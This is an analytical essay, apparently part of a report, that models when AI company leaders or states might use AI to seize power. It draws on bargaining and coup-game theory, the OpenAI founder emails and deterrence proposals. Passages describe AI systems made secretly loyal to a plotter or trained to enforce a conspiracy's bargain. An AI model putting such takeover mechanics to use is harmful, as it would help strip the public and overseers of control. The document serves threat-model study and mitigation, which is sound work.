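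The law also makes some bargains easier. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, whereas a company leader can rely on courts to protect his property and contracts. Ordinary ownership, pay and status can give him reasons not to seize power, without any explicit agreement about a coup. But the courts can hold him to his side of the bargain only while the state is stronger than he is. If his AI systems could overpower the state, he could break the bargain unpunished, much as some countries can break treaties.

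### What could make promises credible

One approach is verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how inspectors might account for a company's or country's computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and few firms make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could establish what most chips were doing and reduce "dark compute", the computing power that nobody has accounted for. Brundage also suggests the authorities might switch off hardware remotely if its owner broke the rules.

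Verification would help with private information, and it could help with commitment problems if it revealed a breach early enough for others to stop it. In the example where a fight destroys 10% of the benefits, the parties would need to keep the leader's chance of success from shifting by more than about 11 percentage points in total. But checking chips alone would not show whom an AI system obeys. Two other contributors to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, warn that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

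Another approach is to share control of the AI systems, so that no one can break the agreement alone. A company, a government agency and an independent body might all have to approve any change to a system's instructions. If each had a 10% chance of approving an illegitimate change and they decided independently, all three would approve it 0.1% of the time. The real figure could be far higher, because a plotter in one of them would try to recruit or replace the other two. The plotter might also steal a copy of the system and run it elsewhere.

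AI systems could also refuse to help anyone seize power. If refusal reduced the leader's chance of success from 30% to 5%, an attempt that reduced his payoff by 0.1 would have a negative expected value, and nobody would need to offer him a deal. Refusal would also make his promises more believable, because he would be less able to break them later. Outsiders would need to confirm that he couldn't retrain the systems or secretly make them loyal to him. The same restriction would have to cover presidents and generals, because a company leader has little reason to give up control of his AI to a government that could use it for its own coup.

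## Fear that a rival will seize control first

However generous a bargain the government offers, it is worth little to a leader who expects somebody else to overthrow that government. Fear of a rival therefore lowers S, the value of making no attempt. Suppose that in the running example a rival will seize control with probability r unless the leader does so first, and that the rival would leave him with nothing. Then

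S = 100(1 − r)

p* = 100(1 − r) / 1,000.

If r is 0.5, S falls to 50 and the threshold halves to 5%. If r is 0.9, the threshold is 1%. The threshold falls because the leader has less to lose by trying, not because the prize has grown or his odds have improved.

The threshold falls this fast only if losing to the rival is as bad for the leader as failing in his own attempt. If failure means prison, valued at −500, but the rival would leave him with nothing, a 50% chance that the rival seizes power lowers p* only from 40% to about 37%. If the rival would imprison him too, the same chance lowers S to −200 and p* to 20%.

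### A leader who doesn't want power

The same fear can tempt someone to seize power even if he would prefer that nobody did. Suppose a leader values a future without a dictator at 100, his own dictatorship at 60 and his rival's at 0. Suppose also that a failed attempt would do 10 units of damage and leave the rival's chances unchanged.

| Rival's chance, r | S | F | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 70 | No chance is high enough |
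| 40% | 60 | 50 | 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 20 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 17% |

He would not seize power while r is below 40%, because his own rule would be worse than taking his chances. Above 40% he starts to consider it, although his opinion of dictatorship hasn't changed. His rival may have reasoned the same way about him.

### Acting first and acting early

*Preemption* means acting because a rival is about to act. *Prevention* means acting now because a rival will be stronger later, even if he has no plans yet. A leader who learns on Monday that a rival has scheduled a coup for Friday might preempt it. A leader who acts because he expects the rival's next AI system to make a coup possible is acting preventively. He can't rely on the rival's promise not to stage a coup, because the rival could break it once he is stronger.

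Preemption requires evidence of a plan, while prevention requires a forecast of what the rival will be able to do and a guess about what he will then want. A preventive attacker also gives up more by acting, because if he waited, the rival might fall behind, lose his job or accept inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in a paper discussed below that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and no nuclear war with China followed.

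### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Preemption can produce a fight that neither side wanted. In 1960, Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

Suppose two leaders are both doing well, with W = 1,000, F = 0 and S = 900. A leader who attempts a seizure while the other waits has an 80% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 800 to him. The leader who waits keeps his 900 only if the attempt fails, so his position is worth 180. If both try, each has a 40% chance of success. Each cell lists the first leader's payoff first.

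| | Second leader waits | Second leader attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First leader waits | 900, 900 | 180, 800 |
| First leader attempts | 800, 180 | 400, 400 |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. This game has two, one where both leaders wait and one where both attempt to seize power. Waiting is better if the other leader waits (900 to 800), and attempting is better if the other attempts (400 to 180). Both leaders prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but a leader who thinks the other is more than about 31% likely to make an attempt does better to make one himself.

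Each leader's fear also adds to the other's. Suppose neither knows how much the other values the status quo, S. Each thinks the other's S has a 50% chance of being 950 and a 10% chance each of being 750, 820, 850, 890 and 920. A leader at 750 would attempt a seizure even if he were sure the other would wait. A leader at 820 therefore faces at least a 10% chance of an attempt, which is enough to make him attempt one too. That raises the chance to at least 20% for a leader at 850, and so on.

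| Chance that the other attempts | Lowest S at which waiting is better | Who now attempts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | The leader at 750 |
| 10% | 826 | The leader at 820 |
| 20% | 857 | The leader at 850 |
| 30% | 895 | The leader at 890 |
| 40% | 941 | The leader at 920 |
| 50% | 1,000 | The five leaders at 950 |

A one-in-ten chance of meeting a reckless opponent leads every possible leader to attempt a seizure, though nine out of ten would have waited if they had trusted their opponent to wait. A small change can stop this. If the leader who values the status quo at 820 valued it at 830 instead, he would wait, and so would all those above him.

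Reassurance works here only because each leader does best to wait if he expects the other to wait. If the first to move succeeded 95% of the time, an attempt against a waiting opponent would be worth 950, more than the 900 from peace. Each leader would then do better to attempt a seizure no matter what he expected the other to do, and both would end up with 475. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which trust cannot solve in a single round.

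Researchers at RAND have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma to model the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all work. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI and gets the larger payoff. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries accelerate, even though both could gain by slowing down together. If the risks exceed the advantage, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

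In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a game in which two countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but each ends up sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

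Shared danger can help. In the example above, suppose any attempt carries a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both leaders with nothing. Even with a 95% chance of success, trying to seize power while the other leader waits is now worth 855, less than the 900 from peace. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into Schelling's game, so reassurance can work again.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace between states. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no great power could safely let a rival build it alone, because the rival might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state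 that expected this would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The sabotage would escalate from spying to covert tampering with an AI system's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage, because no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take several extra years. Sabotage lowers p in the formula. If a project gives a state a 20% chance of dominance, and rivals would disable four out of five such projects, its chance falls to 4%, below the 10% threshold of the running example.

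Without such deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues write, officials who thought defeat by a rival was as bad as extinction might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own AI. If going slowly meant a 50% chance of defeat and going fast guaranteed victory, these officials would accept any risk of extinction below 50%. They contrast these officials with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

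Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, that threats of sabotage would make war more likely. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, as in Schelling's game, and might attack over an ambiguous sign. Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, not because each was always ready to attack first.

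He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that data centres be dispersed and hardened so that an attack would achieve little. The proposal relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could take over. He concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack.

### How much the rival could gain

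The main disagreement in Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and the comments below it is whether there would be such a moment. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, no one could then hold it to its earlier promises, so its rivals might have a strong self-interested reason to attack beforehand. He calls this pre-emptive war, but it is closer to preventive war, since the attackers would fear a future capability. He thinks the rivals would much prefer a credible promise to share the benefits, and suggests that better lie detection might one day show whether leaders meant to keep such a promise.

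One commenter, who had investigated the question for a while, puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. Such an advantage would require weapons that could reliably destroy another country's ability to retaliate, and the commenter thinks almost none of the proposed weapons would do that. Another commenter expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that emerge gradually and alarm other governments less than missiles do.

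Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence first and would use any decisive advantage to take everything. In the running example, a 50% chance that superintelligence gives such an advantage lowers p* from 10% to 5%, but a 10% chance lowers it only to 9%. Nobody can yet test either estimate, so two leaders with identical values could reach opposite decisions.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when a state would go to war over AGI. In the version RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the answer depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival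 is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

Import AI warns that advisers who convince governments that AI will be extremely powerful could make them more willing to attack. Uncertainty about AGI isn't reliably safer, because it could make the pressure to attack especially strong, though it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger, according to the RAND summary reprinted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

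### Rivals inside one country

Almost all of this work concerns states, and three things change when the rivals are companies in the same country. The most important is that a state in these models attacks to disable a rival's project, not to rule the rival's people. A company leader can likewise stop a competitor with far less than it takes to seize the country, so fear of a rival may justify stopping that rival without coming close to justifying a seizure of the country.

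Companies also have a government above them, so company leaders can report a dangerous rival to the authorities. They would commit a crime if they hacked a competitor's data centre. Because staff move between companies and talk to one another, company leaders may know more about a competitor's progress than one government knows about another's.

A company leader who fears that a rival will seize control first is in a worse position than a nuclear power that falls behind, because the nuclear power can still threaten to destroy an aggressor. A company has no such threat against a rival who has captured the government and its army, and it may get no second chance. If the leader instead fears a foreign company or state, a coup at home might well help that rival by throwing his country into confusion.

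### The OpenAI emails of 2017

There is little direct evidence of how people who run AI companies reason about such rivals. The best comes from early emails among OpenAI's founders, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2015, according to the court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

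By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and they had begun to fear one another. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed an eventual board of about sixteen, on which he would have 25% of the influence.

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. They worried that Musk would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, even though he then intended to give it up. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and they shared that fear. They concluded that the founders shouldn't adopt a structure that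 would let Musk make himself a dictator. Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over. He told the others either to leave and start something of their own or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

*Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the dictatorship phrase to Musk, but in the email Sutskever and Brockman use it to describe his fear. They accused him of wanting terms that would let him seize power, not of planning to do so. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

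At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman also doubted Musk's promise to reduce his control over time, because in his experience founders rarely give up power over a successful company. This is one party's account of the other, and each side accused the other of having sought control (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*). AP also reports that the judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company in the same field. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's charitable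 mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who would have abused control of AGI.

The emails show that fear of a rival's dictatorship can motivate people to build the same technology themselves, and that they can then come to fear the same thing from their partners. The emails are weak evidence about coups, because the founders were arguing over shares and board seats in an organisation with about 55 employees, and those who feared a dictator responded by objecting to a contract.

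### Reasons not to strike first

A frightened leader usually has other options. He can publish evidence of the rival's plans, ask the government to step in, or propose limits that bind them both. The leader who dislikes dictatorship, for example, thinks his rival has a 50% chance of seizing power. If exposing the rival reduced that to 35%, S would rise from 50 to 65. He values his own rule at only 60, so even certain success would not justify an attempt.

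These options may fail. The government might not believe him, or it might be the rival he fears. If he reveals how he knows about a competitor's system, he may also reveal what his own systems can do. But a seizure needs secrecy, loyal helpers and a lot of luck, so if he thinks he could carry one out, he should explain why he couldn't hold a press conference or meet with legislators instead.

His attempt could also provoke the seizure it was meant to prevent. Suppose that his failure raises the rival's chance from 50% to 80%, because the rival fears another attack or can pose as the country's rescuer. The value of failure then falls from 40 to 10, and p* rises from 50% to 80%. Even his preparations could provoke a seizure. In the game above, a rival who discovered them would act first if they put the chance of an attempt at 31% or more.

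The claim that a rival is about to act is also convenient for anyone who wants power. If the reluctant leader raises his estimate of r from 20% to 50%, he goes from never trying to trying at even odds, and nobody else may be able to check the estimate. If he succeeds, the rival's coup never happens, and he can say he prevented it.

Self-interest can also support a sincere argument. In private notes that emerged in the lawsuit, Brockman asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and what would get Brockman himself to $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) quotes him as writing that Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". OpenAI disputes how Musk's lawyers used the notes, and its *The truth Elon left out* includes a longer extract from a different entry. Still,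 Brockman had both a financial and a principled reason to reject Musk's terms.

One way to tell whether a leader fears dictatorship or only fears losing is to ask whether he would accept the limits he wants for his rival. If he fears dictatorship, he should welcome an inspector in both companies, but if he only fears losing, he will want one only in his rival's. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable".

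### The attempt to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies and the government to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then been working together on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three also hope to launch a joint standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

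On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had then, on its own, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Within hours Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but their proposal was for the future and did not include a matching delay.

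Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plan, lists four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it, so these releases don't prove bad faith, but they do suggest that a company that waits alone could lose ground to its rivals. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, waiting six weeks would use up half of it.

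So far this looks like one company taking a limited risk to reassure the others, with no clear sign that they will do the same. Amodei doesn't expect reassurance to be enough. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, whereas Anthropic's self-imposed wait is 14 days. He argues that only a law can make every company comply, which is how one would solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies were playing Schelling's game, it might be enough for each to verify that the others were waiting.

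Some verification may be on the way. In December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The published commitments don't mention checking whether a company's leader is using its models to gain power.

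Critics distrust Amodei's call for restraint. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic tries to set an example of safety but induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect large companies from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. A company leader who trusted those officials would have less reason to fear his competitors, but if he distrusted them, he would see them as rivals too.

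## Dividing the prize among co-conspirators

In the calculations so far, one person gets the whole prize. But unless AI does all the work, a leader trying to seize power needs helpers, such as engineers who can alter a model's instructions or officers who will keep their troops in barracks. Helpers improve his chance of success, but each expects a share, and any of them can report him.

### What helpers cost

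If the leader in the running example splits the prize equally among five plotters, including himself, W falls from 1,000 to 200 and p* rises to 100 / 200 = 50%. The table repeats the calculation for a much larger prize.

| Plotters | p* if the prize is 1,000 | p* if the prize is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% |

Having to share therefore deters a leader with linear utility only if the prize is modest. If his wants can be satisfied, sharing a vast prize hardly matters to him. Even with logarithmic utility, the leader with $100 billion would need a 21.5% chance of success to try for a fifth of his $10^30 prize, compared with 20.8% for all of it. Sharing matters more to someone who wants to rule alone. If 800 of the 1,000 units come from having no equal, he loses all 800 in a partnership, however rich it makes him, and would need at least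 a 50% chance of success.

Most accomplices would settle for less than an equal share. A junior officer who values his ordinary life at 10 needs only a 5% chance of success to join for a share worth 200, so the leader can offer him less and keep more. If failure is worth nothing to anyone, the leader can find shares that satisfy everybody whenever the chance of success times the whole prize exceeds the combined value of the lives they are risking. If the leader's life is worth 100 and each of four accomplices' lives is worth 10, that total is 140. With a prize of 1,000, the plot then needs a 14% chance of success, instead of the 50% it would need under an equal split. Senior engineers at a leading AI company would require larger shares, because many of them already expect to become rich. If all four accomplices value their ordinary lives at 100, the threshold is 50% again.

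The risk of punishment also increases the share that co-conspirators demand. If the plot has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing to the junior officer, who values staying out at 10, he joins for a share of just over 50. If failure means prison, which he values at −100, he wants more than 450, because 0.2 × 450 − 0.8 × 100 = 10. Four such officers would together want more than 1,800, which exceeds the whole prize.

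A leader who has to share the prize with his helpers has a reason to recruit as few as possible. Suppose ten generals each command a tenth of the army and any six can take power. If they divide the prize equally, each gets a sixth of it when six join, but only a tenth when all ten join. The political scientist William Riker proposed a general rule, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, that people form coalitions just as large as they believe will ensure winning. Riker's strict result is that only *minimum winning coalitions* form, but it requires rational players who know everything relevant, can make side payments to one another and are dividing a fixed total. Plotters rarely know how many people are enough, and they could lose everything by recruiting one too few, so they may want some to spare.

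### Secrecy and informers

Each recruit could also expose the plot. If each of ten accomplices has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the plot stays secret with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A plan that would work 40% of the time if it stayed secret then works only 24% of the time. An eleventh accomplice would have to raise the 40% to more than 42% to make up for the added risk. If the 5% is a monthly risk and the preparations take six months, the plot has only about a 5% chance of staying secret.

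The 5% figure is invented, and the risks might not be independent. If the accomplices would all talk in the same circumstances, for example if investigators questioned the whole team, the plot could stay secret up to 95% of the time. But one person's doubts could also spread to the others and make a leak more likely.

An accomplice must compare his uncertain share with what he could get for informing. A share of 200 with a 24% chance of success is worth 48 if failure leaves him with nothing. If he informs and keeps his ordinary life, worth 10, any reward above 38 makes informing better. A risk-averse accomplice would accept less.

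The government may not have to pay anything if it offers informers immunity. Suppose that prison is worth −100, and that the plot has a 40% chance of success if nobody talks. An accomplice who is sure of the others expects 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 from staying silent, which is better than the 10 he would keep by informing. If he thinks there is a probability q that someone else will inform and send him to prison, silence is worth

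20(1 − q) − 100q = 20 − 120q,

which is less than 10 once q exceeds about 8%. If each of the other nine accomplices has a 5% chance of talking, q is 37%, so he should inform immediately. The others can work this out as well, so a plot whose members were all willing to keep quiet can collapse because they doubt one another.

Informing is less attractive when the plotter already holds office. An engineer can report a chief executive to the government, but an officer who reports a president may have to go to police who answer to him. An informer also needs evidence that others will believe, and must trust the authorities to honour their promise of immunity.

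### Why accomplices doubt the leader's promises

The accomplices also have to trust the leader. Once he has won, he may no longer need them, and no court will enforce their agreement. The same commitment problem can prevent a bargain between opponents. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) argue that a power-sharing deal requires a means of enforcement as well as a division of the spoils.

Suppose the junior officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will cheat him after a victory. If being cheated means getting nothing, his promised share of 200 is worth only 100, and the chance of success he requires doubles from 5% to 10%. If it means being killed, with a payoff of −100, the promise is worth 50 and he requires a 20% chance of success.

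The economist Roger Myerson models this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). In the model, a leader wins an island in battle with the help of captains, and then has to defeat challengers who arrive at random. In the numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year.

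If the two sides are equally strong, a captain has a 50% chance of winning, so the reward for winning must be worth at least 10 to justify the cost of 5. An income that lasts until the next challenger arrives is worth 1 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 4 times its yearly amount, so he needs at least 2.5 a year. Thirty captains cost at least 75 a year, or 83% of the island's revenue.

A large force costs less than its size suggests, because captains will fight for less pay when they are more likely to win. Against a rival with 30 captains, a leader with 20 has a 35% chance of victory and must pay them a total of 71 a year. If he adds ten more captains, his chance rises to 50%, but the total he must pay rises only to 75.

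But after the battle the leader is better off paying no one. If he pays his 30 captains, he keeps 15 a year and wins half of his future battles, which is worth 100 to him. If he cheats them all, he keeps 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 90 × 4 = 360. The captains can foresee this, so none of them will fight for him. The leader can solve the problem by giving them a way to punish him. Myerson compares three arrangements.

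| If the leader cheats one captain | He can recruit nobody against a rival with more than |
|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts him | about 12 captains |
| All the captains desert him at the next challenge | about 16 captains |
| All the captains depose him at once | about 38 captains |

In the third arrangement, the leader gains nothing by cheating, so his captains can believe him. Leaders competing on these terms end up with 30 captains each, and a leader who answers to nobody can't raise a force against them. Such a leader gains by creating what Myerson calls a court, where his supporters meet, learn how he has treated the others and can remove him. The power to remove him doesn't entitle the captains to equal shares. If they insisted on equal shares, the rival groups in Myerson's model would shrink from 30 captains to 18, because each new captain would cost more.

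A secret plot can hardly have a court, because a careful plotter keeps his accomplices apart so that one informer can't betray them all. They are then like the captains in the first row, who deal with the leader separately and never learn how he treats the others. The more the plotter separates his accomplices, the harder it is for them to discover that he has cheated one of them.

Myerson's captains also have some protection that a plotter's accomplices may lack, because their leader will need them when the next challenger arrives. A ruler who expected no more serious challengers would have little reason to keep paying his supporters unless they could remove him immediately.

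### Purges after victory

The accomplices may also turn on one another. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) describe a model they developed with the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which nobody can make a binding promise. Any members of a ruling group who together hold more than half of its power can eliminate the rest, and can then do the same to one another. One person alone is always *stable*, and a larger group is stable if no smaller stable group within it holds more than half of its power.

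Suppose two plotters have 4 and 5 units of power. The stronger has more than half, so he eliminates the weaker. If a third plotter with 3 units joins them, no one has more than half of the 12 units. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three survive.

If a fourth plotter with 10 units joins, the first three together hold 12 of the 22 units. They can safely eliminate him because they know they will be stable afterwards. He is vulnerable because he is by far the strongest member of the group, but with 13 units he would hold more than half the total and could eliminate the other three.

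A small shift in power can upset a stable group. If the plotter with 5 units gained control of a better AI system and rose to 8, he would outweigh the other two combined and could rule alone. A leader estimating W therefore has to consider how long he would stay in the winning group. Bostrom likewise writes in *Superintelligence* that conspirators in a position to seize power have to worry about outsiders infiltrating the plot and about a smaller group of insiders overthrowing them.

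Dictators have good reason to worry about insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How they lost power | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
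| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Insiders were responsible for 68% of these cases. Svolik left out leaders who died naturally in office or departed by a constitutional procedure, so this figure isn't a new dictator's chance of being overthrown. He also counts anyone in the government or the security forces as an insider, even if they hadn't helped the leader take power.

Svolik attributes the conflict to the lack of any independent authority that could enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies. The allies can deter him from taking more power only by threatening to overthrow him. If he takes a little more than his share, they may let it pass because they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed. After several such steps, he may be too strong to remove. Svolik calls a dictator who reaches this point an *established autocrat*, and expects few to do so.

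Regular meetings of a party committee or ruling council can make it easier for allies to notice when the leader breaks the rules. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions make dictatorships more stable, which would explain why some dictators accept them. But these institutions can only reveal a breach, so the allies still need enough power to punish it.

Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. The dictators were more likely to purge civilians than military and security officials, presumably because they needed the officials for protection. But among the military and security officials, those who had played a key part in the coup were significantly more likely to lose their positions than the rest.

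Iraq is one of their examples. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in July 1968 with two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, who became ministers of defence and the interior. Within about two years Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, had persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and later exiled him, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait a year after that. Al-Bakr then removed Ammash by sending him abroad as an ambassador.

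Goldring and Matthews argue that dictators purge their accomplices because people who have overthrown one ruler have shown that they are willing to overthrow another. Key plotters may also be unusually ambitious, so some of the purged men could really have been planning a coup. Either way, an accomplice should expect his part in the plot to make him a target.

Not every group of plotters ends up with a single ruler. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Newson and Trebbi on sub-Saharan Africa and China as evidence against the idea that the winner takes everything. In many dictatorships, several factions share power because none can defeat the others. Scholars disagree even about Stalin. Svolik classes him as an established autocrat after the purges of the 1930s, but Egorov and Sonin cite historians who think he still had to build temporary coalitions in his last decade. An accomplice with his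 own faction may therefore keep his share, while one who contributed only a password or a technical skill has little to bargain with after he has used it.

### When AI systems enforce the division

Advanced AI might give plotters a way to enforce their bargain that earlier plotters lacked. Forethought's report on coups cites an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that artificial general intelligence could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Plotters might preserve their bargain this way by training the AI systems that run the army and police to obey it instead of any one person, and to refuse an order to take another plotter's share. This would protect each member's share, as Myerson's court does, but the members wouldn't have to organise a rebellion.

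Distrust among plotters gives the public some protection. Reliable enforcement by AI systems would remove it by making accomplices easier to recruit. The junior officer who feared a 50% chance of execution after victory required a 20% chance of success to join, but he would require only 5% if he were certain of his share. Enforcement would also prevent the purges in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, because no majority could use the AI systems against the minority.

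The plotters would first have to agree on who builds the systems. Whoever trained them could make them secretly loyal to himself, and an accomplice who couldn't check for this would have to trust the builder as he once had to trust the leader. One party could also pressure the others or run a second system elsewhere, as when a company and a government share control. Technology that solved all these problems might also make lawful bargains more credible, which would raise S and give the leader less reason to join a plot.

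If AI systems replaced all the accomplices, the leader would keep the whole prize, and in the running example p* would fall back to 10%. Forethought points out that a leader who still needed people during the seizure could use AI to replace even his closest allies afterwards. This gives those allies another reason to doubt his promises.

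## Overestimating the chance of success

A leader deciding whether to seize power doesn't know his true chance of success, so he has to compare his own estimate with the break-even probability. In the running example, an attempt with a 4% chance of success is worth 40 units, and making no attempt is worth 100. A leader whose true chance is 4% but who believes it is 12% values the attempt at 120, so he goes ahead and loses 60 units on average compared with making no attempt.

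Moderate errors can compound into a mistake of this size. Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a 58% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has about a 4% chance of success. A leader who estimates each step's chance at 70% will estimate the plan's chance at about 12%.

Overestimating the chance of success changes a leader's decision only if the true chance is below his threshold for trying to seize power and his estimate is above it. A leader with a 10% threshold who always estimates three times the true chance makes the same decisions as a leader who estimates accurately and has a 3.3% threshold.

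### How founders rate their own chances

Researchers can't survey people who are planning coups. The nearest evidence comes from founders and executives, who also risk a lot on uncertain ventures. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to rate their odds of success from 0 to 10 out of 10, and also asked about the odds of "any business like yours".

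| | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |
| Gave odds of 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave odds of 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only about 5% of the owners thought their own business was more likely to fail than to succeed, although earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as optimistic as those who were well prepared.

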